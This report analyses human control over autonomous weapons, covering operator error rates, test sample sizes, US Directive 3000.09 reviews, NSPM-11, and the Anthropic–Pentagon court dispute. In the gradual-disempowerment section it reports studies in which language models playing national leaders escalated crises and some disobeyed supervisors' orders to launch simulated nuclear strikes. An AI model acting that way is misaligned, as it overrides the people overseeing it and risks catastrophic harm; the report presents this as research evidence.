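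People can also make mistakes by trusting a machine too little. Kahn and colleagues say that the air defence system on the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down.

The case for a human fail-safe depends on people and software making different mistakes. Suppose an operator working alone would wrongly attack 100 of 1,000 civilian vehicles, and software working alone would wrongly attack 50. If an attack requires both to agree and their mistakes are unrelated, they will wrongly attack only about five. If the operator copies the software, they will wrongly attack 50, and the operator adds only delay. Real crews will fall somewhere between these two cases.

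Requiring agreement also has a military drawback. If the operator and the software each recognise 90% of tanks, and their errors are independent, they will both approve attacks on only 81%. Human error is therefore a good reason not to rely on an unaided operator, but it does little to justify removing an operator who catches what the software misses. An assessor can test whether the operator does this by giving the same set of pictures to people alone, to the software alone, and to people using the software.

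### What an assessor can measure

Each way that control becomes nominal leaves signs that an assessor can look for in records or exercises.

| Problem | What to measure | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time | How long operators spend on each request at the busiest times | Many answers come faster than a proper check allows |
| Too many requests | Requests per operator, and how many warnings they dismiss | Operators answer faster as the queue grows |
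| Poor information | The age of the information, and whether operators can consult a source the software did not use | Operators see only the software's picture and label |
| Pressure to agree | Refusals before and after an order to speed up | Only refusals need a written explanation |
| Automation bias | The share of deliberately planted errors that operators approve | Operators approve errors that they catch when the label is hidden |

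An average decision time can hide rushed decisions. If an operator spends 55 seconds on half of the requests and 5 seconds on the rest, the average is 30 seconds, but half of the targets have not been properly checked. An assessor should ask for the full range of times, especially the shortest.

A refusal rate means little unless the assessor knows how often the software is wrong. In the countryside search described earlier, the munition passes 60 civilian heavy vehicles and mistakes 1% of them for armour, which produces an average of 0.6 false requests. If there is also one real tank, about 38% of requests are false. An operator who refuses only 2% of requests therefore catches at most about one in 19 of the false ones. A high refusal rate does not prove careful checking either, because the operator may be refusing the wrong requests.

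Planted errors avoid this difficulty, because the assessor knows the right answer. During an exercise with the weapons disconnected, the assessor adds pictures of civilian vehicles labelled as tanks to the normal flow of requests. Some errors should be visible in the picture, and others should require the operator to consult a map or call another unit. The errors should also be unfamiliar, because a crew can learn to pass a familiar test without learning to think. Hawley recalls that an Army board criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills".

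The planted errors must be rare, or operators will be more alert than they would be in war. If one request in 100 is a planted error, a test with 50 errors needs 5,000 requests, or about 42 hours of work at 30 seconds each. Several operators could share this over a few days. Even if they catch all 50, the true rate of missed errors could be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence.

The result can then help decide how large an area the munition may search. This table uses the same countryside figures and assumes there is no armour in the area.

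| Share of mistakes the operator catches | Chance of a wrong strike over 20 km² | Largest area that keeps the chance at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 1.7 km² |
| 20% | 38% | 2.1 km² |
| 50% | 26% | 3.4 km² |
| 80% | 11% | 8.5 km² |

If a crew does badly, the army can add operators, launch fewer munitions at once or give the crew better information, and repeat the test. If the crew still catches almost nothing, the approver should treat the munition as if it had no operator and use the first row, regardless of any approval step described in the design documents.

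## Testing, reviewing and approving a weapon

The calculations for the example munition have so far assumed that its software's error rate is known. Testers have to measure this rate, and officials have to decide whether it is low enough. Directive 3000.09 contains the most detailed published procedure for doing both.

The Directive does not require a human in the loop, although people often describe it that way. Much of it is a procedure for approving weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, which would be unnecessary if an operator had to approve every attack. Yet in June 2026 a defence official told a reporter that under the Directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities", according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The official may have meant that a person always decides to launch the weapon, but by that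 definition even a mine has a human in the loop, because a soldier decided to bury it.

### Rules for the designer

Designers must build the weapon so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The other design rules are more concrete. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from an operator. It must be protected against tampering and hacking, and the relevant staff must be able to audit and explain its technology and data. Its controls must show trained operators which actions they need to take, which actions the weapon will take, and how to switch functions on and off.

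If the example munition has no radio link, it cannot receive input from an operator, so it has to stop. Its maker would have to show that it breaks off after 40 minutes and at the edge of its search area. The time limit needs only a clock, but stopping at the boundary is harder because the munition has to determine its position even when the enemy is jamming satellite navigation.

Designers must also minimise failures. The Department of Defense defines this as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission. The Directive gives no number for an acceptable level, but it makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Without a threshold, testers cannot tell from a weapon's error rate whether it has passed.

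### What a test without mistakes proves

Every autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon has to go through realistic testing, however the Pentagon buys it. Suppose the threshold for the example munition is that it must mistake fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles for armour. Testers remove the explosive, fly the munition past *n* civilian vehicles and count the mistakes. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no mistakes would be 0.99ⁿ. The testers want enough vehicles to bring that chance down to 5%, so that a perfect result would be very surprising from a weapon that bad:

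**0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ log 0.05 ÷ log 0.99 ≈ 298.1**

Testers need to test the munition on 299 vehicles without a mistake to be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, they need 2,995 vehicles. If the munition makes one mistake, they need 473 vehicles to show that the rate is below 1%.

The test result determines how large an area an officer can search. In the earlier countryside example, an error rate of 1% limited the search to about 1.7 square kilometres. Searching all 20 square kilometres at the same risk required an error rate of about 0.085%, and showing that a weapon meets that rate takes a test on roughly 3,500 vehicles without a mistake.

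A weapon also has to be much better than the threshold to pass reliably. If the munition's true error rate were 0.1%, ten times better than required, it would still have about a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 299 trials and failing. The manufacturer could reasonably ask for another attempt, but repeated attempts also give a bad weapon more chances to pass by luck. A munition with a 1% error rate has about a 22% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Reviewers should therefore ask for the results of every attempt.

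These figures hold only if the trials are independent and the test conditions resemble those in which the army will use the weapon. Flying past the same lorry 299 times reveals little about other lorries. Weather causes the same problem. If the software fails only on one day in ten, as in the earlier example, and testers do all their flights on one randomly chosen day, they have a 90% chance of seeing no failures.

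The number of trials needed grows quickly as testers cover more conditions. Four kinds of light, three seasons and five types of vehicle make 60 combinations. If testers spread 299 trials evenly over them, each combination gets about five, and five trials without a mistake are consistent with an error rate as high as 45%. Getting the original level of confidence in every combination would take 17,940 trials. Testers can reduce the number by concentrating on the combinations that seem most dangerous, and the approver can forbid launches in the rest.

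Simulation is cheaper, and under the Directive testers are to use it whenever feasible to check software changes. But a simulated muddy lorry is useful only if the software reacts to it as it would to a real one. Testers can verify this by filming some real passes, recreating them in the simulator and seeing whether the munition makes the same mistakes. If it doesn't, thousands of simulated trials add very little.

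The Directive also requires tests against "adaptive adversaries". The formula does not work for these tests because it applies only when nobody is choosing the difficult cases. An enemy might discover that a certain kind of netting makes a bus look like armour, then drape it over buses to waste the attacker's munitions or cause a scandal. Testers can hire a team to look for such tricks. If the team finds nothing in two weeks, the result is encouraging, but it cannot be expressed as a percentage.

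Testing takes money and staff. The Pentagon's latest budget request would cut funding by two-thirds for its operational testing office, which oversees realistic tests of major weapons, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

### The legal review

Lawyers also review the weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states that have joined the protocol to determine, when they develop or acquire a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined, but it has had its own rules on such reviews since the 1970s. Under the Directive, lawyers carry out a preliminary review before development and a full one before fielding, and they also review modifications.

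The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering and whether soldiers can direct it at military targets. For the example munition, the last answer depends on where the army plans to use it, so the lawyers can give only a provisional answer until they have test results for those conditions. They might find it lawful in a desert but be unable to judge its use over farmland because nobody has tested it there.

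A favourable review does not make any particular attack lawful, so the officer who launches the munition must still judge proportionality each time. States are not obliged to publish their reviews, and most do not, so outsiders can rarely check whether the lawyers had adequate evidence.

### Two senior reviews

Autonomous weapons also need the approval of three senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding, unless they belong to an exempt class. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. This is a shortened version of what they must verify:

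| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes it possible | Demonstrations show that the equipment, training and tactics allow it |
| Time and area | The weapon's design keeps it within the commander's intended limits | Covered by the tests |
| Testing | Testers have adequate plans | Testers have assessed the weapon in realistic conditions |
| Correcting faults | The design reduces the chance and effects of failure | Engineers have shown that they can reprogram it quickly |
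| Monitoring | No specific check | Staff are ready to watch for changes in its use and surroundings |
| Law | Preliminary review complete | Full review complete |

The first review takes place while engineers can still change the design fairly cheaply. If the reviewers decide the example munition needs a radio link, engineers can add one to the drawings much more easily than to 10,000 finished drones.

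The first review, required "before formal development", can come late, because most programmes start formal development only after engineers have reduced the main technical risks and finished a preliminary design. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the Directive does not cover the earlier laboratory phase (Breaking Defense, 2023). The second review, before fielding, is harder to avoid because even a prototype counts as fielded once the department makes it available for operational use.

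It is hard to judge how strict the reviews are. Before the 2023 revision, Horowitz confirmed that no part of the department had yet triggered the full process, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about reviews after the revision, a spokesperson said the Pentagon could not comment on any particular weapon, so the public cannot tell whether officials have ever rejected one.

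### Exempt classes and urgent waivers

Four classes of weapon do not need the senior reviews:

- semi-autonomous weapons without an autonomous mode
- supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects, when attacks come very fast or in large numbers
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels by attacking objects
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against objects, such as jammers

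The Directive explicitly exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review, although the Congressional Research Service writes that they need it too. Exempt weapons still have to meet the rules on design, testing and legal review. Officials are supposed to document why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding.

The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is oddly broad. A gun defending a crewed ship is exempt only if it is meant to stop sudden or overwhelming attacks, when sailors might die waiting for an operator. The exemption for a gun defending a drone boat has no such condition, even though there is no crew to protect. It covers only "materiel targets", and the Directive refers readers to a separate dictionary for the meaning of "materiel". An approver should ask whether the gun might attack a boat with people in it.

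The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior reviews when there is an urgent military need. The weapon must still go through testing and legal review, which the Directive requires separately. But the Directive sets no expiry date for a waiver and does not require officials to do the missed reviews later. A deputy secretary could add both conditions. An army facing an invasion, for instance, might be allowed to use the example munition for six months based on 299 trials, with its searches limited to very small areas, while testing continued.

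### The example munition's route

The three versions of the example munition take different routes:

| Version | Category | Senior reviews |
|---|---|---|
| No radio link | Autonomous | Both |
| Abort button | Operator-supervised autonomous | Both |
| Approval required | Semi-autonomous | Neither, if it has no autonomous mode |

Adding an abort button does not exempt the munition from the senior reviews, because the exemptions for supervised weapons cover only defence and this munition searches for vehicles. The approval step does exempt it, so its maker has a strong incentive to present the munition as semi-autonomous. Officials therefore have reason to examine the evidence for the exemption carefully, including whether a unit could switch the approval step off.

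Reviewers would probably scrutinize the version without a radio link most closely. The Directive incorporates the Pentagon's five ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". Nobody can disengage or deactivate this munition once it is in the air. The reviewers might decide that it satisfies the principle because it deactivates itself at the edge of its area and the army could ground the remaining munitions after a bad strike. Or they might decide that someone must be able to stop each munition, and refuse approval until the maker adds a link. The text allows either reading, although a general ban on weapons without a link would be hard to reconcile with the rest of the Directive.

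If the tests cover only open country in summer daylight, officials can approve the munition for those conditions alone instead of rejecting it or approving it everywhere. They can also set a maximum search area based on the error rate that testers have proved.

### When a software update reopens the decision

An approval applies to the weapon that testers examined, but engineers will keep changing its software. The Directive requires new senior reviews if a new version's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those the officials approved, though it does not define "substantially". It also requires enough retesting after any change to show that important safety features still work.

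The safest interpretation is that a change is substantial if it could affect what the munition attacks or how many civilians are nearby when it attacks. In some cases, this interpretation is stricter than the Directive requires. The table applies it to some likely changes.

| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| A clearer battery display | A check that nothing else has changed |
| Retrained recognition software | The recognition tests, then senior review unless the results match the old version's |
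| Trucks added to the target profile | All tests and reviews |
| A larger maximum search area | Legal and senior reviews |
| Use over farmland instead of desert | Tests over farmland, then legal and senior reviews |
| New enemy decoys, with no change to the software | Tests against the decoys, then senior review if the munition does worse |

Retraining is the hardest case because fixing one fault can introduce another. Engineers might train the munition to stop mistaking harvesters for armour, and later find that it has started attacking fire engines. The old version's 299 successful trials do not prove anything about how the new version treats fire engines. But repeating thousands of flights after every update would leave the old fault in service for months, and the Directive calls for engineers to be able to correct faults quickly.

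Testers can reduce the delay by keeping a library of recorded flights that the engineers have never seen. They can run the old and new versions on the same recordings within hours and have a person look at every vehicle for which the results differ. They can then use a smaller number of real flights to check that the new version also works in the air. The library becomes less useful each time engineers learn which recordings caused trouble, because they will adjust the software to those recordings, so testers need to keep adding new ones.

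The last row of the table shows that an approval can go out of date even if nobody changes the weapon. The approver should give each approval an expiry date, so that someone has to look at the evidence again.

### The revision due in September 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September. In August, the official list of directives from the Department of War (the Pentagon's secondary name), *DoW Issuances*, still gave the directive's date as 25 January 2023. No revised text appears to have become public by early December. Until one does, designers and outside critics have only the 2023 version to work from.

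The memorandum also requires annual reviews of the Directive. CSIS describes this as the Directive's first fixed revision cycle, but Horowitz explained in 2023 that the department already had to reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years, and that this deadline was the reason for that year's revision. Annual reviews have a better chance of keeping up with the software. They also mean that the rules might change while a weapon is in development, so the Pentagon should say which version applies to a weapon that has passed its first review but not its second.

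The president's instructions could lead to looser or stricter rules. The policy behind the update includes removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a drafter could count the first senior review as one of them. But the policy also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is "controllable", meaning that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. Applying that definition to each weapon in flight would rule out the munition without a radio link, which officials can approve under the current Directive.

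Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, worries that the Pentagon will loosen the rules too quickly. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 June, Gallego (2026) asked six questions and wanted answers within two weeks:

- How will the new directive prevent friendly fire, including strikes that follow a recommendation from decision-support software?
- Has the department assessed whether adversaries want to use incidents with autonomous weapons to turn allies against hosting US forces?
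- How is it balancing speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates a weapon into hitting friends or civilians?
- What protects civilians in countries that host US forces?
- Have allies received briefings on autonomous weapons in their territory, and how often?
- Who is responsible for preventing and responding to civilian harm, and does the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works on these weapons, have its own staff for this?

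The second and third questions add a military reason for careful testing. If a hastily fielded drone kills people in a country that hosts an American base, that country's government might close the base. An enemy that knew how to fool the drone could deliberately cause such an incident, much more easily than it could attack the base. Random trials would not reveal this weakness, so testers are likely to find it only if they deliberately try to fool the drone.

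Gallego had received no reply a week later, according to NOTUS. Horowitz, who had left government by then, was less worried because he trusts the armed forces to want reliable weapons. They have good reason to avoid hitting their own side, but this protects civilians less, since a weapon can be reliable enough for its users and still endanger people who live near the target.

### What Congress requires

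Congress has mostly asked for information. Under the defence act for 2024, the secretary of defense must notify the defence committees of any change to the Directive within 30 days and explain the reasons, so lawmakers may learn about the revision before the public does. The 2025 act requires annual reports to lawmakers on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029. The 2026 act requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of any waiver. These duties make it harder for the Pentagon to use waivers routinely in secret, but they do not let Congress veto a weapon.

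The Senate Armed Services Committee's defence bill for 2027 would put the Directive's review process into law, so that a defence secretary could no longer abolish it by rewriting a policy. The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and forbid the use of AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon. According to the Arms Control Association, the committee took most of these provisions from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted them. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons technology.

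Some of the bill's requirements are stricter than the Directive's. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene in or end an attack, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The weapon would also have to record how it selected its targets. Read literally, these rules would exclude the example munition without a radio link and older weapons such as the CBU-105, whose submunitions pick vehicles within seconds. The senators may have meant only that someone must supervise the operation as a whole. They should clarify which they mean before the bill becomes law, because a manufacturer cannot design a weapon around both readings.

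The record of near misses would also help with testing. If 50 units each have one near miss with a weapon and never report it, each may think its own case was a fluke. If all 50 reports were collected in one place, engineers would see that the weapon has a problem.

The Senate committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9 on 12 June, a week after the House committee approved its own version by 44 to 12, according to MeriTalk. Both chambers then had to pass their bills and agree on a common text. The Senate's rules on autonomous weapons do not appear to have become law by early December. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that on 30 November, Pentagon officials were still preparing for the possibility that Congress would not pass legislation they want for the new command. Because the Senate bill proposes a similar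 command, this suggests that the bill was still unfinished.

### British and NATO policy

America's allies use different words for a similar idea. According to The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, Australia's coalition partners have three policy formulations among them, all based on the same body of law.

Britain requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The Ministry of Defence said in 2022 that this could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set in advance. An officer who gives the example munition a small area and a short search time might be sufficiently involved, even without a radio link. Britain also says it does not have fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. If setting limits counts as human involvement, the munition is arguably not fully autonomous under British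 policy, although it is autonomous under the American definition.

JSP 936, which the UK Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, explains how British defence organisations should make their AI dependable. It requires them to appoint a senior person responsible for the ethical use of AI. It is broader than Directive 3000.09 because it covers all defence AI, from headquarters software to drones, and applies from planning to disposal. The Directive is more specific about weapons, since it names the officials who must approve one and lists what they must verify. An approver could use both, and the British rules would help ensure that nobody overlooks the software that suggested the search area.

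NATO adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. They closely resemble the Pentagon's principles, which also call for appropriate levels of judgment and care and for the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. NATO does not review its members' weapons, so each country decides for itself whether a weapon meets the principles. Two allies could reach opposite decisions from the same test results, which would be a problem if their troops were fighting together.

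### Whether "appropriate" needs a definition

None of these policies defines "appropriate". The US government deliberately left the word undefined because it holds that no single level of human judgment suits every weapon and mission. That is a good argument, since a definition strict enough for using the example munition over a busy town could stop a ship's crew from defending themselves.

Critics want firmer limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current Directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal concerns about autonomous weapons. The Senate bill lists features that a weapon must have but, as NOTUS points out, does not explain what human judgment would look like. A weapon could therefore have every required feature even if its operator never looked at the screen.

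Nobody has written a complete definition of "reasonable care", but judges have applied the term to thousands of accidents and published their reasons, so a driver's lawyer can look up what courts expected of other drivers in the rain. "Appropriate" has no comparable public record, because the Pentagon does not publish its reviews. In June 2026, DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* described the department as largely unforthcoming about how it applies the Directive. A vague term is sensible in a general policy, but combined with secrecy it is a defect, because two groups of reviewers could set very different standards without anyone outside noticing.

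The Pentagon could fix much of this without a general definition. For each approved weapon, the reviewers could write down which judgments people must make, who must make them, when, and with what information. They could publish a version without the technical details and give Congress the full text with the annual report. For the example munition without a radio link, the entry might read: "An officer trained on this weapon's known errors must have a sighting of the target less than five minutes old, must have checked the area for civilians with a source other than the munition's own software, and may not authorise a search larger than 1.7 square kilometres." Critics would then know what the Pentagon considers appropriate, even if they thought that five minutes was too long or that no such weapon should exist.

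## Keeping people in charge of the pace and direction of military AI

The Pentagon reviews autonomous weapons one at a time. It could approve fifty of them, each for good reasons, without anyone deciding how much of a war software should run. That decision belongs to the governments that buy military AI, though suppliers, rival states and voters also influence it.

### How sensible decisions can add up

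Suppose a targeting officer checks 48 proposals in an eight-hour shift, which leaves ten minutes for each. As the software improves, it finds more targets, and commanders raise the officer's quota by a quarter every year. After one year the officer has eight minutes per target, which may be plenty. After ten years the officer has about 64 seconds, although no commander ever decided that this was enough time to check a target.

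*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) applies this worry to whole armed forces. It borrows the idea of *gradual disempowerment* from Kulveit and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that competition will lead people to hand AI one task after another until they have little influence left. In the military version, an arms race rewards speed, efficiency and lethality, so commanders replace human operators with machines that are faster and perhaps cheaper. Refusing to do so starts to look irresponsible. Eventually operations become too complex and opaque for anyone to supervise in practice.

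Rivalry matters because speed gives an army an advantage only if it is faster than its opponent. Suppose two armies each need ten minutes to fire at a target they have spotted, and spend eight of those minutes on human checks. If one army cuts two minutes of checks, it fires first. The other then cuts four minutes to get ahead, and so on, until both fire in two minutes with no human checks and neither has an advantage. Both might prefer the original ten minutes, but neither can safely restore its checks unless the other does too.

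Going back to manual work also gets harder with time. The American corps that used Maven to do the work of 2,000 people with 20 could not quickly find the other 1,980 if the software failed. The added staff would need training, and few officers who had done the job by hand would be left.

Leaders could also give up some control over the direction of a war by relying on software for advice. Fujimoto and Benz cite an experiment in which five language models played national decision-makers in simulated crises. All five tended to escalate, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. In a later study of 12 models, some disobeyed their supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. These models are now old and the crises were invented, so a government would have to test the model it plans to consult.

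The evidence for gradual disempowerment in armed forces is thin. Fujimoto and Benz do not measure it, and they say researchers still need to define it formally. Bode's history of air defence fits the pattern, but other cases don't. The Royal Air Force modified Brimstone so that a person could pick the target, and American leaders declined to field LOCAAS even though it had passed its tests. So armed forces can resist the pressure, at least when rules of engagement or an obvious danger give someone a reason to object. A gradual change, such as a quota that rises by a quarter each year, may never give anyone such a reason.

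### The risks of going slowly

The obvious objection is that slow adoption can also get people killed. A ship without automatic defences may sink. A country that waits may lose a war to one that didn't, and its people would then have no control over either side's military AI. The White House makes a version of this argument in NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum, where it accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. Fujimoto and Benz also report objections to arms control in general: openness can reveal weaknesses to an enemy, and some scholars think a successful agreement can make war more likely by upsetting the balance of power.

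The argument that delay is dangerous is convincing when seconds decide the outcome, as when a missile approaches a ship. It is much weaker when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for twenty years. Saving nine minutes on that target gains an army very little, and the strike on the school in Minab shows the harm a skipped check can do. Anyone who makes this argument should therefore name the task and estimate the losses from waiting.

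An army can also adopt software quickly without making the change permanent. A headquarters could use Maven every day and still keep a reserve of analysts who practise without it several times a year. Paying for the reserve would offset some of the savings, but the army could slow down later if it had to.

Fujimoto and Benz propose that each country might insist on its adversaries keeping people in control, because an enemy officer is less dangerous than a system that pursues military objectives without compassion. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning false in 1983, was such an adversary for the United States. Fujimoto and Benz ask whether a military AI system could leave room for disobedience like Petrov's. They say that if a system is too dangerous to allow such disobedience, people should question whether to build it.

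### What NSPM-11 orders

The US government has put speed first. NSPM-11 replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration, and Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. NSPM-11 requires agencies to give national security staff the most advanced AI models "without delay". Agencies had 120 days, until 3 October, to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt new models from several companies.

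The memorandum also orders training, research on making AI controllable, and standard methods for testing it. The testing methods were also due on 3 October, a month after the deadline for revising Directive 3000.09, so officials had to rewrite the rules for autonomous weapons before the new tests were due. The annual reviews at least give them a chance to link the rules to the tests later.

The memorandum calls for military AI to be controllable, but its definition doesn't specify who must monitor and correct a system, how quickly, or whether the correction must come before any harm. A system meets the definition if an operator can abort its strikes, but it might also meet it if an army studies last month's strikes and then updates the software. The memorandum's only mention of human oversight is an accusation that competitors neglect it.

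The same definition would make a good test for military AI as a whole. Someone would have to track how many decisions software makes across the armed forces and have the power to reduce that number. NSPM-11 does not require this.

The White House's National Security Presidential Memorandum on AI relies on the chain of command, which it defines as a "properly designated succession of individuals". Software cannot be a link in such a chain, so there is always a person to hold responsible. But the definition does not limit how much each person may delegate, so a general who authorises a thousand strikes with one signature is still in the chain. The memorandum's section on accountability also covers free speech, ideological bias, surveillance and Americans' privacy, but does not mention civilians in a war zone. The US privacy group EPIC complains in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential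 Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays only "lip service" to constitutional rights.

The rules for suppliers are much firmer. Agencies must make sure no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially change it without the government's approval. That is reasonable, because soldiers cannot depend on a weapon that its maker might switch off during a battle. Agencies must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year. The memorandum doesn't say whether refusing to support a particular use counts as acting against its policies. A classified annex was due within 90 days, so outsiders cannot know the whole policy.

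### A command for autonomous warfare

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command will have "service-like authorities", meaning powers similar to those of the Army or Navy, to speed up the use of drones and robots across the armed forces. Hegseth wants to combine buying weapons with using them, and to move decisions and money closer to front-line units.

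A team called Project Agincourt has a year to set up the command. According to its 30 November memo, which Vincent obtained, the team plans to send the president a nominee for commander by 7 January 2027 and have the command operating by 1 October. Its approved mission is to build and sustain large numbers of cheap unmanned systems quickly. The mission statement does not mention human judgment, though the Directive would still apply to the command's weapons.

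A single commander for drones could make it easier to control the pace of adoption. Many offices now buy drones separately, whereas Congress could question one commander about the total. But the commander's organisation would exist to field drones quickly, so it would have little reason to slow down. The senior officials who approve autonomous weapons and the people who test them should therefore stay outside it.

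Congress may also have less influence than it expects. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo says that if Congress doesn't pass any, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Hegseth could then create much of the command in practice before lawmakers decide whether they want it.

In the same speech, Hegseth announced Project Meridian, which will identify the capabilities the armed forces need for future wars. Its directors include Elon Musk and Palmer Luckey, whose companies could supply some of those capabilities. The Pentagon is thus letting some suppliers influence the direction of military AI, even though it has spent much of 2026 in court with a supplier that wanted to limit two uses of its product.

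### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

That supplier is Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude. US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military always prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. These facts are undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which gives the most detailed account of how the dispute began.

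In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, where a mistake could be grave, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers never anticipated when they wrote existing law. Anthropic offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

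At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other suppliers had never raised them and would never have a veto over the department. Anthropic had until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for companies whose products might expose the government to sabotage or spying. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions, which would mean treating Claude as essential rather than as a danger to national security.

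Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth ordered the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, though Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months. On 9 March Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws.

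The courts reached opposite conclusions:

| | District court in San Francisco, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by | Judge Rita Lin | Three judges, 2–1 |
| Subject | A designation under a military procurement law, and the wider bans | A designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law |
| Was Anthropic a security risk? | No reasonable basis for the claim | "Ample support" for the claim |
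| Was it unlawful retaliation? | Yes | No |
| Result | Struck down the designation and the wider bans | Let the Pentagon exclude Claude |

Lin found that Anthropic could not interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it. The government first claimed that it could, but later dropped that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin noted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but could not punish Anthropic for criticising it.

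The appeals court gave more weight to the Pentagon's fears. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an important operation to fail. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that two of the judges had stressed how unpredictable AI models are at the hearing in May. That unpredictability is a reason for caution about any company's model, and it also supports Anthropic's claim that such models should not yet control weapons.

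On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree, because it has overturned similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court appears not to have decided by early December. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and its contractors' defence work, but contractors can do other business with Anthropic.

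### Whether a company should set limits

The best argument for the Pentagon is democratic accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law, but neither can remove the head of a private company. If every supplier had its own list of forbidden uses, a commander might have to check a dozen contracts before acting. Writing for a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to the uncertainty that arises when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

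Such uncertainty could arise even though Anthropic could not switch Claude off. If Claude proposed search areas for the example munition and an officer accepted them, lawyers could disagree about whether this was "lethal autonomous warfare", and an army could lose time while they argued. A vague restriction is a problem for a commander, so the Pentagon could fairly demand a precise one.

The best argument for Anthropic's restrictions is that a manufacturer often knows best where its product fails. A company that makes a parachute for loads of up to 100 kilograms can refuse to certify it for 200, even if dropping 200 kilograms is lawful. Amodei conceded that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. The restrictions only meant that Anthropic would not supply Claude for two military uses. They were purely contractual, since Anthropic could neither enforce them technically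 nor see how the Pentagon used the model.

This argument is stronger for autonomous weapons than for surveillance. Testing can show whether a model recognises targets reliably, but whether the law protects Americans' privacy well enough is a political question, and a company has no special authority to answer it. Anthropic can still decline to take part, as any seller can.

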